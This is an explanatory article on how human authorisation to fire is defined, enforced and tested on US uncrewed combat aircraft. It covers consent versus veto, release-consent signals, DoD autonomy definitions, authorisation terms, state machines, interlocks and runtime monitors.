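# Controlling and testing weapons release on autonomous combat aircraft

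## What has to happen before an uncrewed aircraft can fire a weapon?

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that flies with crewed aircraft and carries out tasks a person gives it, some of which involve firing missiles. The US Air Force has ordered two types of CCA and has promised that a person will make every decision to fire. Engineers have to build that promise into the release logic, the conditions in software, hardware and procedure that must all hold before a weapon leaves the aircraft. The release logic depends on two human roles. The commander sets what force the aircraft may use, against what, where and when. The operator directs the aircraft during the mission, sometimes from the cockpit of a nearby fighter, and gives or withholds consent to fire.

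### The aircraft and their two kinds of software

General Atomics builds the FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril builds the FQ-44A Fury. A Y in front, as in YFQ-44A, marks a prototype. Both aircraft are meant to fly with crewed fighters and give them more reach, sensors and missiles. When the U.S. Air Force ordered both into production in June 2026, it planned to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). Three months later, Secretary of the Air Force Troy Meink announced a goal of at least 500 in service by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Vengeance and Fury*). By the end of November, each type had fired a missile (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*).

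Each aircraft runs two kinds of software. Flight software handles takeoff, landing and holding a flight path. Mission autonomy software decides how to carry out a combat task that a person has outlined. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026) describes an early trial of mission autonomy software in which Collins Aerospace's Sidekick program controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours while an operator on the ground sent it commands. The first combat jobs are narrow. FlightGlobal (2026) lists firing air-to-air weapons, taking tasks from pilots in crewed fighters and sending those pilots sensor data.

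The Air Force buys the mission software separately from the airframe. Six companies hold contracts, three of them are funded to compete now, and the service plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027. Every program has to fit a common government-owned architecture, so that the Air Force can move it between types of aircraft and update it often. This helps competition but complicates safety, because the program that lines up the shot may change many times in an aircraft's life. If a safeguard exists only inside that program, someone has to prove it again after each change.

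### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a hostile aircraft is approaching, too far away to see by eye. Before a missile can hit it, people or machines have to detect, track and identify the aircraft, select it as the target, authorise the attack, and then arm, release and guide the missile. People and machines split this work differently in a crewed fighter, a remotely piloted drone and a CCA.

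In a fighter, the radar detects objects and a computer turns the returns into tracks, which are running estimates of where each object is and where it is heading. The pilot manages the radar and also gets help from a controller on the ground or in a radar aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), a manual of training rules, grades that help by how much the controller provides. Under "close control", the controller gives the pilot headings and altitudes for the intercept. Under "tactical control", the normal level in training, the controller passes target information to a particular flight and the pilots work out their own positions. A remotely piloted drone such as the MQ-9 Reaper typically has a crew of two in a ground station, a pilot and a sensor operator. They search for things on the ground, mainly with cameras and radar, and the sensor operator keeps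 the camera on whatever they find. On a CCA, software detects and tracks objects itself or receives a track over a data link. The Fury's first missile shot, in July 2026, started that way. Anduril's Mark Shushnar told Breaking Defense (2026) that the company's Lattice software "ingested a target track" before anyone gave the aircraft its task.

Identification is harder. A fighter pilot weighs whether and how the other aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder replies, along with radar data, where the aircraft came from and what the controller reports. Drone crews study video, often for a long time, and compare it with intelligence from other people. A CCA's software can combine the same kinds of data, or accept an identity that a person or another aircraft has already assigned to the track.

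The data can be wrong in all three cases. In *Ready, Fire, Aim*, Browne, Harp and colleagues (2025), writing as Air Force test pilots, warn that cockpit displays sometimes show friends as enemies, enemies as friends, aircraft where none exist and empty sky where aircraft are flying. An experienced pilot can notice that the picture makes no sense and look for more information. Browne and colleagues doubt that software will do this reliably, and note that when an AI agent beat an F-16 pilot in the simulated AlphaDogfight Trials, it had perfect information about the other aircraft. Those trials took place in 2020, so they are poor evidence about the software of late 2026. The warning about displays is still more relevant because it doesn't depend on who is flying, and an operator who identifies the target for a CCA may see the same errors.

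The next step is selection, which means choosing this track as the one to attack. A fighter pilot selects the target and decides to fire under rules the commander set before take-off, sometimes after asking a controller for clearance. A drone crew usually selects a target together with people outside the ground station, one of whom often has to clear the attack before the pilot fires. On a CCA, either a person names the target or the software proposes one. The main legal distinction in US policy concerns this step, with semi-autonomous weapon systems engaging only what an operator has selected and autonomous ones able to select targets themselves. In the July shot, an operator selected the target and authorised the attack in one act, by tasking the aircraft to engage it.

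Arming and release come next. The fighter pilot sets a switch to arm and presses a button or trigger. The drone pilot does much the same at a console, and the command reaches the aircraft over a satellite link about a second later. On a CCA, software sends the commands to the missile and its launcher after the operator consents.

The last step depends on the weapon. An AIM-120, the radar-guided missile that both CCA types have fired, can receive updates on the target's position from an aircraft before its own radar takes over. A fighter's pilot keeps tracking the target during that time, and software does this on a CCA. With a laser-guided missile, a drone's sensor operator holds the laser on the target until impact and can sometimes steer the missile away to an empty spot if a civilian walks into view. There is no equally dependable way to divert an AIM-120 after launch, so the important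 decisions have to be made before release.

### In the loop, on the loop

Writers usually classify these weapons by whether a human is "in the loop", meaning the machine stops at some point and waits for a person to act, or "on the loop", meaning it goes ahead while a person watches and can step in. Neither phrase specifies which of the eight steps in an engagement the person controls.

In its account of the July shot, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force says that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release them. In the same account, General Dale White, who oversees the programme, welcomes evidence that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements can both be true on UK Defence Journal's reading, in which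 a human sets the parameters and authorises the attack, and the aircraft then carries out parts of the sequence. How much control the human has then depends on how wide the parameters are and how long they last.

Having a human in the loop can mean different kinds of control. In one hypothetical case, the aircraft shows the pilot a single track seconds before launch, and the pilot decides whether it may fire. In another, the pilot marks out a block of sky and approves attacks on any hostile aircraft that enters it in the next twenty minutes, so the pilot may never see the aircraft that the missile hits.

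The word "autonomous" is also misleading. The U.S. Air Force's training manual uses "autonomous operations" to mean operations by a human crew that can no longer reach its controllers.

### What silence means

A useful way to distinguish consent from a veto is by what the aircraft does when it receives no human input. If consent is required, the aircraft does not fire until a person approves the shot, whereas under a veto it goes ahead unless a person stops it.

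A consent rule and a veto rule can look identical on a screen while the link works and the operator is paying attention. But if the enemy jams the link, the operator is busy dodging a missile, or nobody reads the message, the aircraft holds its weapon under a consent rule and releases it under a veto rule. An enemy who can jam the link can therefore stop an aircraft from firing if it needs fresh consent for every shot. This is the main military argument for letting people authorise shots earlier or have only a veto.

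Early consent also leaves the operator with only a veto over the shot itself. Suppose the operator authorises an attack and the aircraft needs three minutes to get into position. The operator can call off the attack during that time, but it goes ahead if they do nothing. In Shushnar's account of the July test, the tasking came first and a missile was then fired "as instructed". The account mentions no further approval in between, though there may have been one. A designer who wants consent to the shot itself has to require a second human act just before release, or make the first permission expire quickly.

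### Two old barriers: master arm and release consent

Crewed aircraft have long had barriers between deciding to fire and releasing a weapon. The best known is the master arm, a cockpit switch with safe and arm settings. The pilot's release button works only when the switch is set to arm. Setting the switch to arm does not by itself fire a weapon.

Designers also keep arming and firing separate in the bomb rack. Its safety interlock blocks release until a separate condition is met. The US standard for bomb racks, *MIL-STD-2088B*, requires that setting this interlock to ARMED neither opens the latches that hold the bomb nor supplies the power that would start a release. Ground crews likewise remove each barrier while others are still in place. In *Ground Operations*, a US Navy training text, the ordnance crew pulls the safety pins while every armament switch is at off or safe and the pilot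 keeps both hands in view. For forward-firing weapons, the crew does this near the runway with the aircraft pointing towards unpopulated land.

The less familiar barrier is release consent, an electrical signal defined in MIL-STD-1760, the US military standard for the electrical connection between an aircraft and the weapons or other equipment it carries. EverySpec's *MIL-STD-1760 Rev. D* page lists revisions of the standard up to October 2007. As engineers at the company LTV explained in the U.S. Air Force's *Design Principles and Practices for Implementation of MIL-STD-1760 in Aircraft and Stores* (1987), the aircraft sends the missile its commands as digital messages over a data bus, a line shared by many kinds of traffic. A separate wire carries the release consent signal, which is either enable or inhibit. The missile may act on a safety-critical command only while the signal is set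 to enable.

A false "fire" message on the data bus should have no effect if the release consent wire is at inhibit. In LTV's words, "The release consent signal is not a firing signal", and the missile may respond to the change to enable only by accepting commands. The enable signal has to be in place at least 20 milliseconds before the command arrives, and the aircraft can switch it back to inhibit. An electrical fault at one weapon station must not enable the weapon at another.

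The standard lets the designers of each aircraft and weapon choose which commands need the signal. LTV's engineers expected these to include firing commands and anything irreversible, such as starting a missile's internal battery. Jettison, the unarmed release of weapons to get rid of them, normally runs through other equipment and bypasses this connection, so guarding only the release-consent wire doesn't guard every way a weapon can leave the aircraft. LTV's engineers name two kinds of jettison that can use the connection: dropping chosen bombs from a rack that carries several, and firing a rail-launched missile unarmed.

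The name "release consent" can also mislead, because it refers to a signal the aircraft sends to the missile, not a person's approval. The LTV engineers note that in theory the aircraft can switch this signal to enable at any time. In a crewed fighter, the signal depends on a pilot with a master arm switch and a trigger. A CCA has no pilot on board, so a computer has to set the signal. If the mission autonomy software both sets the signal and sends the firing command, a single fault in that program could get past both barriers. The barriers stay independent only if the signal depends on something the mission software cannot change, such as a separate unit that waits for the operator's consent.

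### Simulated, inert and live

Testers test these barriers with different kinds of shot. In a simulated shot, the aircraft and its operator go through the decision process without releasing a weapon. An inert weapon has the body of a real one but no working explosive warhead. Some inert missiles stay attached to the aircraft. In the "captive carry" flights that DefenseScoop (2026) described in February, a YFQ-44A carried inert missiles so that the Air Force could check the fit, the structure and the safety of carrying them. Other inert missiles have a working rocket motor and are launched. A live weapon has a working warhead.

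In headlines, "live" has a looser meaning. When the Air Force called the July event a live-fire test, "live" meant that a real missile left a real aircraft. The missile was inert and its target was a computer-generated aircraft, Air Force Times reported in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026).

Mixing up these terms can kill people, because someone who believes a real weapon is simulated has no reason not to fire it. U.S. Air Force training rules require crews practising attacks in support of ground troops to state which of their weapons are actual and which are simulated, and the controller must read the actual load back to them.

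## What does an authorisation to fire cover?

The U.S. Air Force promises that CCA will not fire autonomously. General White's remark about autonomy "within pilot-defined parameters" is compatible with that promise only if the parameters specify a target. This is because the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (DoD Directive 3000.09, 2023) classifies weapon systems by who picks the target, regardless of who or what picks the moment of launch.

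### What software may do once a person has picked the target

The Directive's glossary defines target selection as identifying "an individual target or a specific group of targets" to attack. Once activated, a semi-autonomous weapon system should engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Within that limit, software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, guide a missile in its last seconds and choose the "timing of when to fire".

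An operator could therefore tell a CCA to shoot down one particular aircraft and send no further commands. The software would fly the CCA to a good position, wait for the right moment and fire. The Department of Defense counts this as semi-autonomous, a term the Air Force also used for CCA in its July announcement.

The Air Force's promise appears stricter than the Directive because it leaves the operator the "decision to release any weapon system", while the Directive reserves only the choice of target for a person. If software chooses the moment of launch, the "decision to release" has to mean the operator's earlier approval of the target. That reading is defensible, but it is probably not what most readers would understand by the phrase.

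White's phrase also fits a looser arrangement, in which the pilot sets only a block of airspace and a length of time, and software finds the targets. The aircraft would then be employing weapons autonomously in the Directive's sense, and the promise would be false. The Air Force's announcement doesn't list the parameters, so it doesn't show which arrangement White meant.

A specific target group has to be a "discrete group", such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft, one formation of tanks or one flotilla of ships. A general class of targets doesn't count, and neither does a type, such as a model of aircraft. An operator can therefore select "those four fighters heading south" but not "any Su-35", meaning any Russian fighter of that model. This holds even if four Su-35s are the only aircraft around, because "any Su-35" would also cover aircraft that turn up later, which the operator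 can't have had in mind.

These definitions state clearly who selects a target but are vague about how. The Directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and for displays that trained operators can readily understand, but it sets no minimum for what the operator must know or how long they must look. If software labels a track hostile, puts it at the top of a list and offers it to the pilot, a pilot who taps "accept" half a second later has selected a target under these definitions. The glossary also doesn't define "activated", although both of its main definitions depend on what happens after activation. On a CCA, activation might mean take-off, arming or the pilot's approval of an attack.

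### Why a veto alone makes the system autonomous

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition expressly includes systems that an operator can override. A system is "operator-supervised", but still autonomous, if its design lets an operator step in and end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur".

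If a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) picks a target, shows the pilot a ten-second countdown and fires unless the pilot objects, it is an autonomous weapon system under US policy. This is true however alert the pilot is, because not objecting to a target doesn't count as selecting it. A system with even one such mode generally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before it enters service.

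If the operator selects the target and can then only veto the launch, the system is still semi-autonomous, because the software chooses only the timing. The Directive therefore doesn't require the operator to consent again just before release.

### The terms of the permission

The Directive requires a system to complete an engagement within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to stop or go back to the operator. Beyond time and area there is only a reference to "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", so whoever designs the authorisation has to decide what else goes in. A usable one would fix at least:

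- which targets the aircraft may attack, whether one track, a list of tracks or anything that fits a description
- the area
- the time window in which a missile may leave the aircraft
- how many weapons the aircraft may use
- how good the identification has to be, and who or what may make it
- what makes the permission expire early, such as a lost link or a change in the target
- who may withdraw it

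The authorisation has to make clear whether the area limits where the target is at launch, where the missile may hit it or where the CCA itself may fly. A jet flying at 900 km/h covers 10 km in 40 seconds, so a target 10 km inside the edge of the area at launch can be outside it before a long-range missile arrives. This matters a good deal if the edge is a national border.

A time limit alone isn't enough to end a permission to fire. If a pilot gives a CCA ten minutes to attack an enemy aircraft and the enemy turns for home in the second minute, the CCA is still permitted to fire until the ten minutes are up. Expiry conditions tie the permission to the situation the pilot saw when granting it.

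Identification needs the most care, because an authorisation to attack "hostile aircraft" is incomplete until someone specifies the standard for judging an aircraft hostile. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), a US military doctrine publication, distinguishes positive identification from procedural identification. Positive identification uses evidence about the aircraft itself, such as a transponder reply or a visual sighting. Procedural identification depends on whether the aircraft keeps to the agreed routes, heights and times. An aircraft that does counts as friendly, and one that doesn't may count as hostile if nobody has positively identified it. An airliner that strays off its route with a broken transponder could therefore meet the procedural standard for "hostile".

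Who applies the label also matters. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that some air-defence systems, including the Patriot missile system and Aegis-equipped ships, can identify aircraft automatically. This saves work and time when there are many aircraft to sort, but it can lead to attacks on friendly forces or civilians.

There is a case for letting more people cancel an authorisation than grant one, because a mistaken grant can kill the wrong people, while a mistaken cancellation usually just means a missed shot. But an enemy aircraft that escapes may go on to fire at the crewed fighters that the CCA was protecting.

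### Hold, tight and free

Air-defence commanders have long used much shorter orders to limit when units may fire. Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only if it is under attack or formally ordered to. Under "weapons tight", it may fire at targets it has confirmed as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. In U.S. Air Force doctrine, these orders set the weapons control status, which is one of three tools for managing an air battle, along with warning conditions and fire control orders. Commanders may delegate the authority to use these tools down to the tactical level.

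Of the items listed above, these orders mostly set an identification standard. They don't name targets or specify how many missiles to fire. They work because the crew already has rules of engagement, a briefing and some sense of what the commander is trying to do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that such rules may add, for example, a ban on firing at targets beyond visual range or across an international boundary.

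A CCA given only a "weapons tight" order could attack any aircraft its software confirmed as hostile, which would make it autonomous under the Directive. "Weapons free" would be even more dangerous, because the CCA could also attack aircraft that nobody had identified. Only "weapons hold" fits the Air Force's promise, but it has an exception for self-defence. The crew of a fighter judge for themselves whether they are under attack, whereas on a CCA software could make that judgment. The authorisation should therefore state whether the CCA may ever fire to defend itself.

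The old orders make more sense as a limit on what an operator can approve. If the commander has set "weapons tight", a pilot can't authorise a CCA to attack an unidentified aircraft. If the commander changes "tight" to "hold", any active authorisation should lapse unless the commander expressly keeps it in force.

Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine separates commit authority, which allows a commander to send a fighter to intercept something, from engagement authority, which allows an attack. Even where one unit holds both, the decision to attack is still separate. A CCA could likewise receive one message sending it to intercept and a later one allowing it to fire, instead of the single tasking that seems to have covered both in July.

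### One enemy flight, three authorisations

In a hypothetical engagement, four enemy fighters fly towards a US formation in which an F-22 pilot directs two CCA with four missiles between them. The pilot could authorise an attack on one named track, on the flight of four, or on any hostile aircraft inside a marked box of sky during the next ten minutes. After the pilot gives one of these authorisations, a fifth aircraft appears close to the four. It might be another enemy fighter, a damaged friendly jet or an airliner.

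| | One named track | The flight of four | Any hostile aircraft in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the targets | The pilot | The pilot, as a group | Software |
| What software still chooses | The approach and the moment of launch | Also the order of attack and which missile goes to which aircraft | Also which aircraft to attack, and perhaps whether each is hostile |
| The fifth aircraft | Off limits | Off limits if the pilot approved a fixed list; up to software if the permission follows the formation | A target if it is in the box with a "hostile" label |
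| Class under US policy | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous if the group stays fixed | Autonomous |

Naming one track leaves the least to software, but the permission attaches to that track, and tracks become unreliable when aircraft fly close together. If the fifth aircraft crosses the target's path, the computer may swap their labels, and the permission would then apply to the wrong aircraft. An AIM-120's own radar may also find the fifth aircraft instead of the target. The Directive accepts such homing missiles as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are in the area the missile searches. An authorisation could go further and require the CCA to hold fire whenever an unselected aircraft comes too close to the target.

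For the flight of four, the answer depends heavily on how the display draws it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe "formation tracking", in which a single symbol stands for a whole formation and shows how many aircraft are in it, sometimes as an estimate. If the pilot approves that symbol and the number then changes from four to five, it's unclear whether the pilot has approved an attack on the fifth aircraft. A fixed list of four tracks would exclude it, but if the permission follows the formation, software would in effect have added a target.

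Air-defence crews already make this kind of inference in "formation assessment", where they extend one aircraft's identity to others that seem to be operating with it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this as "guilt by association" and warn that it makes attacks on friendly aircraft more likely and can also protect hostile aircraft that fly near friendly ones. The Directive's phrase "discrete group" supports the fixed list. Suspending the permission whenever the number of aircraft changes, until the pilot has looked again, would be safer still. One weakness of the fixed list is that if two of the four fighters turn back, they stay on it.

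Under the box authorisation, software treats the fifth aircraft the same as the other four. At 900 km/h an aircraft covers 150 km in ten minutes, so one that was 150 km outside the box at approval can be inside by the time the permission ends. Whether the software fires on it then depends on the label "hostile", and whoever or whatever assigns that label has more influence over who dies than the pilot who drew the box. A limit of four missiles would cap the damage, but the software could fire one of the four at the fifth aircraft and let one of the original fighters through.

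There are still good military reasons to want the box. Like any consent given early, it remains valid if the link is jammed or the pilot is busy. It also applies if the four fighters split up or more follow them, but only because a human no longer chooses the targets.

A shot can also stay within its authorisation and still be a mistake. The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement by what commanders and operators intended, regardless of what they authorised. If the pilot drew the box to stop four fighters and the CCA shoots down an airliner inside it, the engagement was authorised but unintended. Engineers who check only that every shot was authorised would count it as a success.

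### Who gives the permission

Early on, the Air Force pictured a fighter pilot flying near the CCA. DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’* covers a November 2022 briefing at which Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel said a person would consent "to weapons coming off an airplane". He imagined that person going through the possible targets and telling the drone "live, live, die". The person decides about each aircraft in turn, so this authorisation is as narrow as the one-track authorisation. It also improves on a plain order to attack the third aircraft, because it expressly forbids attacks on the other two.

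At the same briefing, Major General R. Scott Jobe said he expected the pilot to use "some sort of designation on a screen or a button", at least early on. He promised "a human in or on the loop", which could mean that a person must approve a shot or that a person can veto it. But in his example the pilot targeted "a particular track", which would be semi-autonomous. He added that a person might also have to approve some uses of tools other than missiles, because these could do as much harm if something went wrong.

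Fighter pilots can now direct these aircraft in flight. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an MQ-20 Avenger, another General Atomics combat drone, over a Nevada test range (Defense One, *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight*, 2025). In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single CCA, a YFQ-44A (D'Urso, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, 2026). The aircraft's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The F-22 will be the first fighter to pair with CCA, and the Air Force is also considering the F-16, F-35A, F-15E and F-15EX.

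The October flight is good evidence that a fighter pilot can direct a CCA, but weak evidence about authorisation, because "simulated combat tasks" could mean anything from a mock missile shot to pointing a sensor. The flight also helps identify the "pilot" who defined the parameters in White's July statement. Crewed fighters had flown alongside CCA that summer without controlling them, so this was probably an operator on the ground.

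Pilots ask different things of the software as they get used to it. AFA's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026) is the transcript of a February panel held by the Air & Space Forces Association, a US non-profit. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter purchases, told the panel that pilots trying out the controls at first wanted all the information and control over every detail of what the CCA did. Once they had watched the software do a task hundreds of times in simulation, they wanted to see less and preferred to give orders like "plays", the set moves an American football team rehearses and calls by name. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit is working out how to use CCA, said that the mental burden of managing them was still "quite high".

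Plays seem a sensible way to save the pilot's attention during manoeuvres. But if a play can end with a missile launch, calling it also authorises the launch, within limits that planners set before the flight. The pilot may remember the play's name better than the size of the box. The Directive requires controls that help operators make informed decisions about targets, for example by clearly indicating which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. For a play that includes a shot, the display would at least have to show whether the operator or the system picks the target.

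Permission to fire can come from outside a cockpit. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, a 2024 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, works through three fictional air campaigns and assigns control by mission. When fighters go looking for enemy aircraft, CSIS would have a pilot direct the CCA because the situation changes fast. In its example, the leader of two F-35s, each with four CCA, meets more enemy aircraft than she expected and sends the CCA to jam and harass them while the crewed jets pull back. For air defence over a wide area, CSIS prefers control by an air-defence commander working through a radar aircraft or a ground centre. Most strikes on supply lines would also be run from a command centre. In close support of troops, the controller would be with the troops.

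CSIS based these recommendations on reasoning about scenarios, and calls for exercises and war games to test them. They deal more with who directs the aircraft than with who approves a shot. For interdiction, CSIS expects humans to be "in the loop, encoding rules of engagement", but a person who only writes the rules in advance has not selected a target. If software then applies those rules and fires, US policy treats the system as an autonomous weapon system, even if the person is described as in the loop.

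Having a ground operator direct the aircraft is also practical, as the YFQ-42A's four-hour trial showed. The choice doesn't have to be permanent, since Jensen said on the AFA panel that no single operator would manage a CCA throughout its day, and that "potentially dozens of different people" might interact with it. The Air Force can still meet its July promise that a human operator keeps command "at all times" if control passes cleanly from one person to the next.

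Passing on a permission to fire is harder than passing on control of the flight path. If the F-22 pilot authorises an attack on the flight of four and then hands the CCA to a controller in a radar aircraft, the controller takes over a permission based on a tactical picture they never saw. The authorisation could lapse at the handover, but then the CCA couldn't fire until the controller renewed it. Or it could carry over once the controller has seen and accepted its terms. That would shorten the time the CCA can't fire, but it works only if the controller checks the targets before accepting.

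## How can the aircraft be held to what was authorised?

An authorisation to fire restrains a CCA only if something on board blocks the release of a missile without it. To build this safeguard, engineers list the conditions the system can be in and decide which changes between them to allow. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 calls such a condition an "operating state", defined as a value, or a list of values, that reflects the system's status. A "state transition matrix" sets out which states the system can move to from each of the others.

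The list of values can get long. For a CCA, it might include whether the missile has power, which track the pilot has approved, how much time is left and whether the data link works. Designers can group combinations of these values under a few plain names.

### Six states and the changes between them

The table below is an illustration and doesn't describe any real aircraft. It assumes a strict form of consent, in which the operator has to act a second time just before release.

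| Change of state | What has to be true | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Safe to simulate | Hardware cuts every real missile off from firing commands | Operator |
| Simulate to safe | The software has deleted all simulated tracks and permissions | Operator |
| Safe to armed but held | The aircraft is inside the commander's area and reports no faults | Operator, if the commander allows arming |
| Armed but held to safe | Sensors confirm that the missile has no power | Operator |
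| Armed but held to authorised | The permission names a target and fits the commander's limits | Operator |
| Authorised to armed but held | The permission has expired, or someone has withdrawn it | Nobody for expiry; operator or commander for withdrawal |
| Authorised to releasing | Every term of the permission still holds | Operator, by a second act |
| Releasing to armed but held | The missile has left and the permission has no shots remaining | Nobody |
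| Any other state to aborted | Someone orders an abort, or a monitor finds a fault | Operator, commander or nobody |
| Aborted to safe | Someone has found the cause and checked the weapons | Operator and ground crew |

There are 30 possible changes between the six states. The table permits 14 of them, including the five into "aborted", and much of the protection comes from the 16 it leaves out. A CCA in a simulated engagement can't go straight to "authorised" or "releasing". An armed CCA can't fire until someone has authorised the attack. After an abort, the aircraft can only return to "safe", so a crew that wants to resume has to arm it and authorise the attack again.

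Any change that brings the aircraft closer to firing requires a person, but permission to fire can be withdrawn automatically. NASA has comparable rules for its critical software. The software must start in a known safe state and reject commands that arrive in a dangerous order, and an operator must take at least two independent actions to override a software function.

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), a set of safety recommendations, gives two definitions of a "safe state". In the main text, it is a state in which the risk is acceptable for the circumstances, so "weapons armed" counts as safe when the system is engaging a target. In the glossary, it is a state in which the system cannot harm humans. An instruction such as "if the link fails, go to a safe state" could therefore leave the missile armed or unarmed, depending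 on which definition the programmer used.

The guide also recommends treating a system as unsafe until someone has verified its state. To verify it, the operator needs to see the state the aircraft reports as well as the last command it was given. Otherwise, an operator who commands "safe" and then sees "safe" on the screen may only be seeing the command displayed back.

### When the permission runs out

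Suppose that at 14:00:00 a pilot authorises an attack on one track. The permission covers one missile and lasts three minutes. The CCA moves from "armed but held" to "authorised", and its mission autonomy software starts flying it into position.

The target turns away, so this takes longer than planned. At 14:02:50 the software has a shot and requests the second consent from the pilot. The pilot is busy and doesn't press the button until 14:02:58, and a weak link delays the message until 14:03:01. By then the permission has expired and the CCA has gone back to "armed but held". No firing command is valid in that state, so the release logic rejects this one. The Department of Defense recommends rejecting such commands and telling the operator immediately.

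The pilot still wants the shot and authorises the attack again at 14:03:20. If the aircraft has stored the late consent, it now has both a valid authorisation and a consent, and it fires before the pilot has agreed to this shot. The precepts guide suggests giving every command that affects safety a time of validity and limiting how long an undelivered message stays valid. Tying each consent to one numbered authorisation would also work, even if a clock is wrong.

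A harder case is consent that arrives at 14:02:59.5, half a second before the permission ends. Release takes time, because the missile has to start its battery and accept its commands. If that takes one second, the missile leaves half a second too late. The simplest rule is to start the release sequence only if it can finish before the permission ends. The pilot then loses the shot by half a second, but without this rule the software may release the missile after the deadline.

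According to the guide, the software shouldn't choose new targets while the link to the aircraft is down, and targets that an operator has already confirmed should have an expiry time. This seems to allow a shot at a confirmed target while nobody can reach the aircraft. But the guide also recommends that the system return to a safe state a preset time after an unexpected loss of the link. A preset time of 20 seconds will usually end the permission to fire well before a three-minute expiry does, but a preset time of five minutes won't, so the pilot needs to know which limit applies before giving consent.

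### Interlocks that don't share a fault

All these states exist in software, and a fault could put the aircraft in the wrong one. An independent interlock blocks release whatever state the mission software reports. The Department of Defense recommends at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent a launch by itself. The commands to arm and to fire should be separate messages that result from separate actions and arrive in the right order, and they shouldn't both originate on the launching aircraft. The department also advises against letting AI control the hardware that releases weapons or ignites rocket motors.

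This doesn't guarantee two human acts for every shot, because the messages only have to come from a "control entity", which the guide defines as a human or software that a human commander has authorised. Another of its precepts allows weapons release with a control entity's consent if the operator has set or checked the criteria beforehand. Software could therefore send both messages and satisfy much of the guide, provided that it wasn't AI and wasn't entirely on the aircraft. If a programme's managers want two human acts, they have to specify a human in their own requirements.

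Independence matters because two barriers with a common weakness can be little better than one. Suppose each of two barriers lets a false firing command through once in 1,000 times. If their failures are unrelated, both fail once in a million times. If one failure in 20 has a cause that defeats both barriers, both fail about once in 20,000 times, or about 50 times as often.

Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook. The mission software and the interlock might run on separate computers but take their position from the same navigation unit. If that unit is wrong by 20 km, both will treat a target outside the permitted area as inside it. They could also share a power supply, a map file or an engineer's misreading of the requirements. The guide recommends separating safety software from other software, both physically and by function. In one of its examples, a ground robot's stability checks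 run on a different processor from its autonomous navigation.

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, the US military's standard for system safety, requires engineers to look for such common failures and for human errors. It also ranks ways of dealing with a hazard by how well they work. Designing the hazard out comes first, then reducing it through design changes, then adding engineered devices such as interlocks, then warnings, and finally signs, procedures and training. A rule telling operators that only a human may fire is a procedure, so it ranks last if nothing in the aircraft enforces it.

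The standard also gives programmes a reason to build interlocks. It grades software by how much control the software has over dangerous hardware. That grade and the severity of a possible accident together determine the minimum amount of analysis and testing. The most demanding grade is for software that can cause an accident with no planned way for a person or another system to intervene. Software gets a lower grade if independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. A good interlock could therefore reduce the analysis and testing needed for mission software that changes often.

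The precepts are recommendations, so two independent barriers are not compulsory. A programme that departs from a precept should document why and have the appropriate official accept the added risk. A joint working group will also recommend whether to revise MIL-STD-882 or replace it with a non-government standard, according to DeLuca, a Pentagon engineering official.

### A simple program that watches a complex one

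An interlock waits for a particular signal or condition, while a runtime monitor continuously checks whether the complex software is about to cross a limit. The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), an introduction to the method led from the Air Force Research Laboratory, describes how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot in May 2016. The pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

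Auto GCAS calculates where a standard recovery would take the aircraft and acts when that path would come too close to the terrain. It does this without interpreting the pilot's actions, so the same monitor works whether a human, a conventional autopilot or a neural network is flying. This is the main attraction for a CCA because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers don't have to verify the monitor again each time the software flying the aircraft changes.

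ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) sets out this arrangement for uncrewed aircraft. It surrounds the complex software with four trusted parts: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor that looks for misbehaviour, a switch that selects which output the aircraft uses, and a recovery function that supplies a safe alternative. ASTM wrote the standard for flight behaviour, so applying it to weapons is an extrapolation. The extrapolation is modest, because the Pentagon's precepts guide cites the 2017 edition as one way to put predictable checks on AI in uncrewed systems.

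For weapons release, the monitor would compare each firing request with the authorisation, and the switch would pass or block the request. The recovery function, which holds the missile and tells the operator, is much simpler than a pull-up. It is available only until the missile can no longer be stopped.

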